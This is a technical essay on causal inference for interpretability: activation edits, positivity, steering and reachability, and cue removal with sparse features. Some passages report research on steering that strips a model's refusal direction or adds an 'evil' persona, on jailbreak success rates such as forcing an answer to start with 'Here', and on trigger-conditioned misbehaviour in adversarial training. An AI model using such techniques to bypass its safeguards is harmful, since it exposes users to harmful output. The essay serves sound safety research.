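Readers need to know which assumption a researcher made, because it can determine which cue an edit appears to move. Joshi and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to specify the exact quantity they are estimating, the kind of intervention that defines it, and the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They graded claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates", and concede that some of these may only reflect the field's usual wording. They attribute the mismatch between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable.

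Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate *Position* paper, propose a more detailed rule. A paper should:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list its assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or say what would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Some researchers argue that papers often report a good score as if it established the cause. They warn that in distributed alignment search (DAS), a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can come from a spurious alignment that the search happened to find.

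Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, a single reader examined ten papers chosen for the purpose, including the one that introduced DAS. None had a section on identifying assumptions, and five conflated a score with causal support. The DAS paper did somewhat better because it partly discussed and partly tested its assumptions.

The second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. But the readers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has one. Lin and Liu counted 19 to 26 papers that gave a score instead of an argument about identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two readers. They caution against treating these figures as estimates for the whole field.

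Their list of assumptions for causal abstraction covers whether the alignment is faithful and whether the search found a genuine one, but omits the assumption that the variables ever vary separately. In the sum-and-difference network, full disclosure would require reporting that patching from (1, 0) to (3, 2) raises the output by 2.8, that the training mazes are equally consistent with this patch moving the cheese or the corner, and that the researcher chose between these two interpretations in some other way, such as by reading the input weights.

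## What causal inference says about combinations that never occur

Medical researchers often face a similar problem. When doctors give a treatment to every patient of a certain kind, there is no record of how such patients fare without it. Causal inference is the study of when the effects of an action can be learned from data, and statisticians in this field have established what researchers can still learn from records with such gaps.

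### Positivity

Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, use heart transplants as an example. Sicker patients are more likely to get a transplant, so it would be unfair to compare everyone who had one with everyone who didn't. Researchers instead compare patients who were equally ill. This works only if each level of illness includes some patients who had a transplant and some who didn't. The general requirement is positivity:

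Pr(A = a | L = l) > 0

for every treatment a in the comparison and every value l that occurs in the population. Here A is the treatment and L is the patient's condition. If doctors give a transplant to every critically ill patient, the probability of no transplant, given critical illness, is zero. The data then contain nobody who could show how critically ill patients do without one.

L only needs to include the variables that researchers must hold fixed to make the comparison fair. If eye colour has no bearing on survival, it doesn't matter whether every blue-eyed patient had a transplant.

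In the maze, the treatment is the cheese's position and L is the corner's position. Researchers must hold the corner fixed because the agent may be following it. If the two cues always agree, the cheese has zero probability of being at 5 when the corner is at 1, and positivity fails for every position of the corner.

### Missing by chance or by design

*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two reasons a combination can be missing. In a deterministic violation, the combination cannot occur in the population, or is so rare that it effectively never does. For example, doctors don't knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it. In a stochastic violation, the combination can occur but happens to be absent from the sample. More data can fix a stochastic violation, but a deterministic one leaves the effect unidentifiable however much data is collected.

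A table cell can be empty because the combination cannot occur or because the sample happened not to include it. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 people in one group received the treatment. Perhaps nobody in that group could have gone untreated. But if each person had a 1% chance of going untreated, a sample of 15 would still contain no untreated person 86% of the time. Researchers have to know how the data arose to tell which explanation is right.

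Maze designers know whether their program always puts the cheese in the corner. If it does, the violation is deterministic, and a billion more mazes from the same program won't help. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) argues that true deterministic violations are very rare, because a sensible question concerns a treatment that is at least possible, and even a forbidden drug sometimes reaches a patient by mistake. The maze program is one of the exceptions, since a maze with the cheese elsewhere is possible but the program never produces one.

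Training data for language models more often contain a few exceptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, study reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. In one experiment, they varied how closely an answer's truthfulness was correlated with how well it followed instructions, then tested the models on answers for which the correlation was negative. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on this test fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. On new examples with the same correlation as in training, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The training correlation was never perfect, so enough data could in principle have eliminated the gap between the two tests.

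In the second experiment, simulated raters judged answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and each group saw only its own type of prompt, so the criterion and the prompt type were perfectly correlated. The researchers trained three reward models, including one designed to discard information about the type of prompt. All three scored just under 55% on the other group's prompts, where guessing would score 50%. They improved once some training examples broke this correlation.

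### Two empty cells

Suppose the cheese and the corner can each be at position 1 or 5, and a researcher records how often an agent finishes at position 5.

| | Corner at 1 | Corner at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese at 1 | 2% | never occurs |
| Cheese at 5 | never occurs | 98% |

Let x be the probability that the agent finishes at 5 when the cheese is at 5 and the corner is at 1, and let y be the same probability with the positions reversed. Without further assumptions, x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1. If both positions of the corner count equally, the average effect of moving the cheese from 1 to 5 is

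½[(x − 0.02) + (0.98 − y)] = ½(0.96 + x − y).

This can be anything from −0.02 to 0.98. The average effect of moving the corner is ½(0.96 + y − x), which has the same range. If an agent follows only the cheese, x is 0.98 and y is 0.02, so the cheese has an effect of 0.96 and the corner has none. If it follows only the corner, the effects are reversed.

The two effects always add up to 0.96, so training determines their total but not how it divides between the cues, just as it determined only the sum of w_a and w_b in the small network. More training mazes would give more precise values for the 2% and the 98% but would not narrow down x or y at all.

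Medical data usually have gaps in only some groups, so they can still give a partial answer. Zivich and colleagues point out that if positivity fails in every group, the data identify only the average outcome under the treatments people actually received. For the maze agent, the equivalent is its behaviour in training.

### Ways to fill the gap

One remedy is to fit a model and extrapolate from it. If only one of the four cells were empty, a researcher could find its value by assuming that the effects of the cheese and the corner add. With two empty cells, the same assumption implies only that x + y = 1, which is true for both the cheese-follower and the corner-follower.

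Flexible models still need assumptions. In the example with 15 treated people, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) gave usable estimates when each final branch had to contain at least ten people. When the minimum was five, it could estimate the chance of going untreated as zero, and calculating the treatment's effect then meant dividing by zero. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) considers trials that exclude everyone above some threshold, such as HIV patients with high counts of a certain immune cell. Even if researchers knew the exact relationship below the threshold, many curves could continue it above.

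A trained network is a model that extrapolates from the cue combinations in its training data. The aim here is to find out how this particular network extrapolates, whereas a medical researcher extrapolates to find out what would happen to patients. A second model fitted to the same training mazes might extrapolate differently, so its predictions would be of little use.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) compare three other remedies in *Transportability without positivity*. They imagine a clinic deciding whether to text its patients an offer of a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections or a message about walk-in testing. They took data from a real trial of the two messages and removed the women to create a gap in the data. Among the remaining men, 53% of those offered a kit got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those sent the walk-in message. But 574 of the clinic's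 1,000 (simulated) patients are women. If we assume nothing about how women respond and ignore differences in age, the kits could change the clinic's testing rate by anywhere from −44 to +71 percentage points.

The clinic could narrow the population and ask only about men. The answer would be sound, but the clinic would still have to decide what to send to women. Similarly, a researcher studying Mini and colleagues' network 5 could ask only about moving the cheese among the 25 squares where it appeared in training. This would not work for network 1, because the cheese was always in the corner during training and there would be no other square to ask about.

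The clinic could also drop gender from the analysis, but this assumes that the kits work equally well for women and men. In the maze, dropping the corner means comparing all mazes with the cheese at 5 to all mazes with the cheese at 1, which attributes the full effect of 0.96 to the cheese. Dropping the cheese instead attributes the same 0.96 to the corner, so the choice of which cue to drop determines the answer in advance.

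Zivich and colleagues favour filling the gap with a simulation model based on outside knowledge of how women's responses differ from men's. They tested it on artificial data in which the true effect was about 0.217. The table gives the results for one of their two calculation methods.

| Approach | Average error | 95% intervals that contain the true effect | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
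| Ask only about men | 0.106 | 4% | 0.112 |
| Drop gender | 0.106 | 4% | 0.112 |
| Accurate simulation | −0.002 | 98% | 0.168 |
| Simulation that is vague about how women differ | 0.078 | 100% | 0.430 |
| Simulation with the differences reversed | 0.205 | 0% | 0.163 |

The "ask only about men" approach goes wrong when someone applies the men's result to the whole clinic. Zivich and colleagues note that the first two approaches are equivalent to a simulation in which women don't differ from men, so both make a strong assumption without stating it. The vague simulation reflected the uncertainty better, because its wide intervals always contained the true value. The reversed simulation was about twice as far off as ignoring gender, and its intervals were narrow enough to look convincing.

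The accurate simulation worked because its settings came from a second trial of 2,000 people, which included the missing group, women. For a network, outside knowledge might come from a maze simulator or from an assumption about the network's architecture, such as that a convolutional channel responds to cheese in the same way everywhere. A researcher who mixed up the codes for the two cues would make an edit equivalent to the reversed simulation. In the two-number network, that researcher would report a weight of 0.3 on the cheese instead of the correct 0.7, and nothing in the training data would reveal the mistake.

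### The shape of the set

Positivity also has a geometric form, which shows when a patch will create a new combination. If each training activation is a point (a, b), a swap takes a from one point and b from another. Every swap produces a point already in the training set if and only if every observed value of a occurs with every observed value of b.

If the set contains every pairing of an a that occurs with a b that occurs, a swap can only produce a pair already in it. Conversely, suppose that swaps never leave the set and that a and b each occur somewhere in it. Some point has that a and some point has that b, so swapping their b values produces (a, b), which must therefore be in the set.

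A set of this kind is called a product set, and it looks like a complete grid on a graph. Grant and colleagues rely on the same fact to prove that swapping coordinates between points eventually produces points outside nearly any shape except a box. If the cheese and the corner can each be at five positions, the complete grid has 25 points. Perfectly correlated cues occupy only the five on the diagonal, so every swap between two different points lands on one of the 20 missing points. The transplant data, by contrast, lack one cell out of four. If we draw two points from the three filled cells, allowing repeats, only one of the nine possible swaps lands in the empty cell.

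Whether a set is a product set depends on the axes. Grant and colleagues describe patching single neurons as patching along the neurons' own axes, but methods such as DAS can choose others. In the coordinates s = (a + b)/2 and d = (a − b)/2, the diagonal a = b becomes a product set, because d is always zero while s varies. Swaps in these coordinates stay within the training activations, but they never separate the cues, because a and b remain equal.

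Even when training includes every combination of cues, some combinations of activations may never occur. Suppose an agent trains with the cheese at 1 or 5 independently of the corner, and its network stores a third number, c, which is 1 when the cues agree and 0 when they don't. All four combinations of a and b now occur. Copying a = 5 into the activation (1, 1, 1) still produces (5, 1, 1), which no maze produces, because the real state for those positions is (5, 1, 0). The researcher can still run the real maze and see whether the outdated c matters.

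### A network returns an output for any combination

The medical analogy does not hold for the empty cell, because a network will return an output for any activation, while nobody can observe how a patient who had a transplant would have done without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. The layers after an edit are just as fully specified, so we can compute the output for the state (5, 1) instead of bounding it. With w_a = 0.7, the output is 3.8.

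Edits also satisfy exchangeability, a condition that causes trouble in medicine. It requires that the treated and untreated groups would have had the same average outcome if they had received the same treatment. Hernán and Robins explain that researchers can't verify this in hospital records, since doctors might, for example, prefer to give donor hearts to nonsmokers when nobody has recorded who smokes. A researcher who edits a network can meet the condition by running the same network on the same maze with and without the edit.

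This resembles a crossover experiment, in which each person receives both treatments in turn. Such an experiment can measure the effect on an individual if the first treatment has no lasting influence, the effect is the same in both periods, and the person would otherwise have done equally well in both. These assumptions are implausible for most patients, but a network with fixed weights satisfies all of them when it is restarted from the same state.

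In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) base a training method on this freedom. They add a new output stage to a trained network, with a separate vector for each of several concepts that people can understand. During training, they replace one concept's vector and hold the others fixed. The input can affect the output only through these vectors, so no other route can distort the comparison.

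In Rountree and colleagues' driving task, exactly one of the concepts "left", "right" and "straight" is active for each input. Switching on "right" during a left turn therefore creates a combination that never occurs. The network still produces a driving command, and the training penalises any change in that command, so they have in effect decided what the network should output for a combination with no data. This is legitimate because they claim only to measure how the concept vectors affect the model's own output, not how a change in the input would affect it.

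### What counts as moving the cheese

Researchers who edit the encoded position of the cheese usually want to claim that the result shows what the agent would do if the cheese were elsewhere. They can compute the output for the edited activation, so positivity is no longer the immediate obstacle. It still matters for finding the code, which takes assumptions of its own. But treating the edit as a case of the cheese being elsewhere is doubtful.

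That step depends on consistency, the last of the three standard conditions. Write Yᵃ for the outcome a person would have under treatment a. Consistency requires that

Yᵃ = Y whenever A = a,

so that the observed outcome of people who received the treatment is the outcome the researcher is asking about. This looks trivially true, but Hernán and Robins show how it can fail. They imagine that Zeus gains 20 kg by exercising less and has a fatal heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same 20 kg by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Gaining 20 kg" is too vague to have a single outcome. "Taking this pill" is precise enough, because it doesn't depend on some other action to bring it about.

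Setting the activation to (5, 1) is like taking the pill, because anyone who repeats it on the same network gets 3.8. Moving the encoded cheese to 5 is more like gaining weight, because in the network with two records of the cheese, the output depends on which records the researcher changes. Woodward's condition against ambiguous manipulations rules out the same kind of vagueness.

Medical studies of how a treatment works offer an even closer parallel. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial that compared a rehabilitation programme with advice alone. The researchers wanted to know how much of the programme's effect on patients' legs came from increased physical activity. They had to assume that a given level of activity would have the same effect on the legs however the patient reached it, which was at best roughly true. An activation is an intermediate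 step between the maze and the agent's move, just as physical activity is between the programme and the patient's recovery.

A treatment can be precisely defined and still be absent from the data. Hernán and Robins imagine a study of transplants by surgeons who have done at least ten in the last five years, using records in which every surgeon has done between five and nine. Nobody in those records received the treatment, a problem Hernán and Robins attribute to a lack of positivity. Similarly, the training data contain no maze with the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1, so there is nothing to compare the edit with.

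Researchers can then go ahead only by assuming that the version they have is as good as the version they want. This may be reasonable if surgeons learn little after their fifth transplant, but not if the records cover only surgeons who have done one. For an activation edit, the assumption is

g(h_edited) = g(h(x′)),

where x′ is the maze with the real cheese moved, h is the part of the network before the edit and g is the part after it. The equation holds if the edit reproduces the activation from the real maze, or differs from it only in ways that don't affect the output. It fails for the network that stores the average of the two positions twice.

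In medicine, experts decide by agreement whether two versions of a treatment are equivalent. For example, they agree that it doesn't matter whether someone jogs clockwise or anticlockwise around a park, though later research could prove them wrong. When network researchers can build x′, they can test equivalence directly by computing both sides of the equation. Otherwise, they too must rely on judgement, or on how well the same kind of edit works for cues they can separate.

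Hernán and Robins recommend asking which randomised experiment an analysis is meant to imitate. For the edited maze agent, that experiment would place real cheese at random, independently of the corner, and record where the unedited agent goes. A full description would specify which mazes to use, how far to move the cheese and what counts as following it. These choices would affect the result even for the same network, because the weight that Mini and colleagues' agent put on the cheese varied with the maze.

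## Could any real input produce the edited activation?

If a maze with the cheese moved produces exactly the edited activation, the maze and the edit must give the same result. An exact match is too much to expect for most edits, because the edited layer has more values than the input image. Mini and colleagues' maze agent receives 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each), and the layer they edited has 32,768 (128 × 16 × 16).

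The layers before the edit can't produce every vector in the 32,768-dimensional activation space. They consist of linear steps, thresholds and maxima, so they turn the space of images into a finite number of flat pieces with at most 12,288 dimensions each. These pieces have no volume in the larger space, just as a few lines on a sheet of paper cover no area, so the chance that any image produces a randomly chosen vector is zero. Mazes cover even less of the space, because there are finitely many of them and each produces a single point.

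This count doesn't rule out any edit in a layer with fewer than 12,288 numbers. Even in the larger layer, copying a whole activation from another maze always gives one that a real input can produce. But an edit that separates two cues changes only part of the activation, so there may be no maze that produces the result.

### Steered activations and prompts

Language models have a similar gap for a different reason. Prompts are countable, because each one is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Mishra and colleagues prove three theorems about adding a steering vector to an activation that a prompt produces.

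Adding a random vector to a reachable activation gives another reachable activation only if the vector exactly equals the difference between two reachable activations. There are only countably many such differences.

The second theorem covers the usual case, in which the vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. The proof uses the squared distance between the steered activation from one prompt and the ordinary activation from any different prompt. This distance is an analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights that make it positive, which rules out the first case. A model that starts from random weights therefore almost surely has no match, and a finite amount of ordinary training doesn't change this.

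The second theorem requires at least two prompts in each set. With one prompt in each, the vector would be the difference between two activations. Adding it to the second activation would give the first, the same result as patching in the whole activation.

In the third theorem, an adversary chooses the vector so that the steered activation matches another prompt's activation at one token. If the adversary adds the same vector at the next token, the two activations almost surely differ there. All three theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, so they don't cover computer rounding.

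### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used ten prompts for each of two edits, one that removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests and one that added a direction associated with an "evil" persona. An algorithm called SipIt worked through each prompt from the start, trying every token in the vocabulary to find one that produced the given activation.

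SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model. The distance to the closest token was near zero for ordinary activations and large for steered ones, though the paper only plots these distances and doesn't list them. The closest token to a steered activation was usually the one already in the prompt, so the search mostly returned the original prompt, to which the model gave its usual unsteered response.

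The activation at the first token depends only on that token, so the search there was exhaustive. It doesn't show whether a longer prompt could come close to the steered activations at later tokens, where the model produces its answer. The team tested this by filling prompts with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model began to comply with harmful requests, as it does under steering. Yet its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

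Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering work through different mechanisms. This is plausible, but total distance is a crude measure. Dozens of extra examples change many things in an activation that are unrelated to refusal, so the distance could grow even if the part that controls refusal moved closer to its steered value. In another test, the Llama model copied a steered answer word for word on request, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

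### Why an exact match is the wrong test

The theorem about random vectors holds for vectors of any length. If a researcher added a random vector a billionth of a unit long, the result would still almost surely match no prompt's activation, even though the change would hardly affect the later layers. Researchers therefore can't judge whether an edit is informative by asking whether some prompt produces exactly the same activation. An unreachable state can also produce sensible output. Li and colleagues found that their Othello model kept predicting legal moves on boards that no game could reach.

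The size of the mismatch is more useful. In the two-number maze network with w_a = 0.7, an error of length δ in the activation changes the output by at most

√(0.7² + 0.3²)·δ ≈ 0.76δ.

If a real maze produces (4.99, 1.01), the agent goes to 3.796, and the edit to (5, 1) predicts 3.8. In larger networks, nearby activations don't always lead to similar behavior. A tiny change can push a unit past its threshold, and even a huge change to an unused unit has no effect, so the two activations should be compared by how differently the later layers respond to them.

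The researcher should also compare the edited activation with the real activation from the maze that the edit is supposed to imitate, which has the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1. A training maze with both cues at 3.8 gives the same output as the edited state (5, 1), which is 3.8, but that match is no evidence about what the agent does when the cues disagree.

### When the inputs are continuous

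Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. They prove that the standard blocks of modern transformers, the networks behind most language models, are surjective. Such a block computes

g(x) = x + f(N(x)),

where N is a step that rescales its input to a standard size and f is any continuous function. Because N's output is bounded, so is f's. Suppose f always lies between −M and M. In one dimension, g(x) then becomes as large as we like when x is large and as negative as we like when x is very negative. It changes continuously, so it takes every value in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to more dimensions. A chain of surjective blocks is also surjective, so some input leads to any activation, including a steered one.

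The two papers are consistent because they allow different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab assume that someone can feed any vectors into the first block, whereas a prompt can supply only the vectors the model assigns to its tokens. As a demonstration, they found input vectors that led GPT-2's last layer to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in the model's training data.

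In a similar but smaller test, Mishra and colleagues put up to 15 freely adjustable vectors in front of a prompt but could not reproduce the steered answers. This doesn't refute the surjectivity result, because they kept the rest of the prompt fixed and because an input that exists can still be hard to find.

The maze agent receives colour values, which are nearly continuous, but Jiang and Haghtalab mostly study networks whose input and output are the same size. The agent's early layers expand 12,288 numbers to 32,768, so the argument from counting dimensions still applies.

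| Inputs allowed | Activations reached in a transformer | Activations reached in the maze agent's edited layer |
|---|---|---|
| Only prompts or mazes | Separate points, which steering almost surely misses | Separate points |
| Any numbers in the right format | All of them | A set with no volume |

Whether an activation is reachable therefore depends on which inputs count as possible. For a question about cheese, only mazes should count. If a picture of coloured noise happened to produce (5, 1), running the agent on it would confirm the edit's output but would not show what the agent does in a maze with the cheese at 5.

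### Steering along a curve

Since exact matches are so rare, several researchers have tried to keep edited activations close to natural ones. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show how an ordinary steering vector can fail to do this. They gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the same mean and spread as the list. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations lay along a curve.

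They then steered the model in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were much more spread out than they should have been. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve instead, the spread stayed closer to 100.

A wide spread in the model's predictions doesn't prove that no real input could produce the edited activation. The unedited model's predictions also became more spread out when the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, and they took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path went outside the set of activations that one family of lists produces, but other lists might produce activations similar to those on the path.

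In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested curved paths on more tasks. They asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth loop through the seven averages. When they steered the model along the loop, its answer moved through the days in order. When they steered it along a straight path across the middle of the loop, its answer jumped between non-adjacent days.

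To compare the two methods, they measured how far the model's answers strayed from the answers it gives without an edit, added up over the whole path:

| Task | Along the curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Curved paths did better by a factor of 2.8 on average. The researchers also worked backwards from the answers, searching for activations that would make them change naturally. The path they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

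The method also worked on a network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. A straight path between two encoded positions produced frames where the car was blurred or its position was unclear, while the curved path moved the car smoothly up the slope.

An activation on a fitted curve isn't necessarily one that a real input could produce. The curve passes through average activations, which no single prompt has to produce, and the points between them are interpolated. The more natural behaviour along the curve is therefore evidence that an edit can work well even if no real input produces exactly that activation.

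One of these experiments comes close to moving one cue while holding another fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned words to the squares of a 5×5 grid and showed a language model a long random walk between neighbouring squares. They fitted a surface through the average activations for the 25 squares. By steering along this surface, they could move the model's encoded position horizontally with little vertical change, and vice versa. They could fit the surface because the walk visited every combination of row and column.

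### A penalty for unnatural edits

The penalty that Grant and colleagues use to keep edits natural, called the counterfactual latent loss, pulls each edited activation towards a target, the average of natural activations with the intended values. If ĥ is the edited activation and h* is the target, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*).

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction.

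This penalty also helped on new cases in the artificial task where it brought edited activations closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues split the task in two, searched for the features' directions in one part, and tested them in the other. Directions found with the penalty did better on this test than those found by rewarding only the expected output. Across runs, smaller distances between edited and natural activations in the first part were associated with higher interchange intervention accuracy in the second. But Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

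### Nothing to aim at

These methods all need natural activations near the intended edited activation. When the cheese is always in the corner, the training mazes produce none.

In the two-number network, the line a = b is the only curve a researcher can fit to the training activations. Steering along it from (1, 1) to (5, 5) gives an output of 5. Moving the edited state (5, 1) to the nearest training activation, (3, 3), gives an output of 3. Neither output depends on the weights, so neither can reveal w_a, as the edit was meant to do. The closer a method keeps an edit to the training activations, the less it can separate the cues.

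Grant and colleagues' penalty lacks a target for the same reason. In the artificial task, they applied it separately to each variable's part of the activation. A researcher could do the same here, taking the target for the cheese's part from mazes with both cues at 5 and the target for the corner's part from mazes with both at 1. But the patch already copies exactly those values, so the penalty would be at its minimum even if the researcher had divided the activation in the wrong place or mixed up the two parts.

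Another option is to estimate the missing activations from the available ones. Sarfati and colleagues' results suggest that this can fail even with data in which each of two quantities varies while the other stays fixed, which never happens with the cheese and the corner in training. They had one curve for different means at a fixed spread, and another for different spreads at a fixed mean. Adding the two curves did not reproduce the activations for other combinations of mean and spread.

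Grant and colleagues faced a milder shortage when they applied their penalty to a large language model. Their dataset had few examples with the values they needed, so they generated a new input for each edit. For the agent, this would mean drawing a new maze with the cheese away from the corner, which the edit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Ruling out a behaviour

Unreachable activations are less of a problem for a researcher who wants to show that an agent will *not* do something. If no activation in a set S leads to the proxy behaviour, then no input whose activation lies in S leads to it either, because the later layers respond to an activation the same way however it arose. Including unreachable activations in S only makes the test harder to pass.

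The reverse doesn't hold, because an activation in S that leads to the proxy behaviour may match no input. The agent may still go to the cheese in every real maze.

The first half of this argument works only if S contains the activations of the mazes that matter, and the training mazes can't show whether it does. In the two-number network, let S contain every state in which a and b differ. With w_a = 0.7, the output is always closer to a than to b, so no edit in S sends the agent closer to the encoded corner than to the encoded cheese. But if the earlier layers write the corner's position in both a and b, a real maze with the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1 produces (1, 1), which is outside S, and the agent goes straight to the corner.

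Making S include every possible activation would solve this, but then a transformer could never pass. Jiang and Haghtalab's result also applies to the layers after an edit, so for almost any output, some activation produces it. An unrestricted search could therefore always find an edit that triggers the unwanted behaviour. In a real network, the researcher must also show that nothing in S triggers the behaviour, and a search that finds no such activation may have missed one.

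The idea of testing a model on more than its real inputs goes back to work on preventing rare but serious failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops a proposal by Paul Christiano. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training then penalises that behaviour. Some of these inputs may be impossible to produce in advance. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. The relaxed version lets the adversary describe such an input instead of producing it, and Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input.

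Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. The adversary must be able to easily find one that triggers unacceptable behaviour, if any exists, and it must still be "easy enough" for the model to behave acceptably on all of them. "An input that contains X" is a valid description, but a description of inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone is not, because it assumes the failure the model is supposed to avoid. The set S must likewise be large enough to include the inputs that matter, but not so large that every model fails.

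Hubinger also weights each pseudo-input by how likely it is to occur once the model is in use, so a description that fits no input gets zero weight. To weight an edited activation this way, the researcher would need to know how likely a real maze is to produce it, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an adversary alters its activations. Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to compare a version of Llama 3 8B that had this training with one that did not. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no common refusal phrases.

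| Model | No attack | First word of the answer forced to be "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Steering still worked on the second model nearly every time, but forcing the first word never worked. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that an attack without access to the activations would succeed. However, the test included only one simple attack of that kind, and another might have worked.

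This approach suits harmful answers better than mazes, because people can recognise a harmful answer from the output alone. In a maze, going to the top-right corner is a mistake only if the cheese is somewhere else. When a researcher edits an activation from a training maze, the real cheese is still in the corner, so whether the agent is following the proxy depends on where the edit has moved the cheese's encoded position. To judge that, the researcher must already know which part of the activation encodes the cheese's position.

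## Removing a perfectly correlated cue from a text classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Using their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), they then found the classifier's reliance on gender and removed most of it, without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

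The classifier consisted of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and a linear probe. Pythia-70M read the biography and produced an activation for each word or piece of a word. The researchers averaged the activations from the model's second-to-last layer and trained the probe on the average, keeping the language model fixed.

### Splitting an activation into features

The individual numbers in a language model's activation rarely have a clear meaning, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, as Perales Valdes and Garg did to edit their robot. Each one rewrites an activation as a sum of a few parts from a long list:

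x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error.

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and the matching f is how active that feature is on the current input. The constant vector b is the same for every input. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, but most features are inactive on any given input. Training makes the error small while charging for activity:

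loss = size of the error + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder represent each activation with few features, and people can often tell what such features respond to. The autoencoder learns these features without labels for their meanings. The researchers trained autoencoders for several places in every layer of Pythia-70M, using about 2 billion tokens of The Pile, a large and varied collection of text. These autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. SHIFT adds the unexplained part back, so an edit changes only the chosen features.

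### How SHIFT works

1. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's confidence in the right label would change if they set each feature to zero. Trying every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they used gradients. They ran this step on the biased training biographies and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. They inspected each of the 67 by hand, looking at passages from The Pile that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most without it. One feature responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession.
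3. They set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier ran.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear probe on the same biased biographies, with the 55 features still switched off.

They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is the share of answers that match what gender alone would predict ("professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman). A classifier that always got the profession right would score 50% on it. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

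| Classifier | Built using balanced data? | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword method | No | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 gender features removed | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
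| Trained on the balanced set | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, who fitted the training pattern. On male nurses and female professors together, its accuracy was 24.5%, rising to 84.5% after the edit and 91.1% after retraining. Since the groups are equal in size, this combined accuracy can be calculated as profession accuracy minus gender accuracy, plus 50 points.

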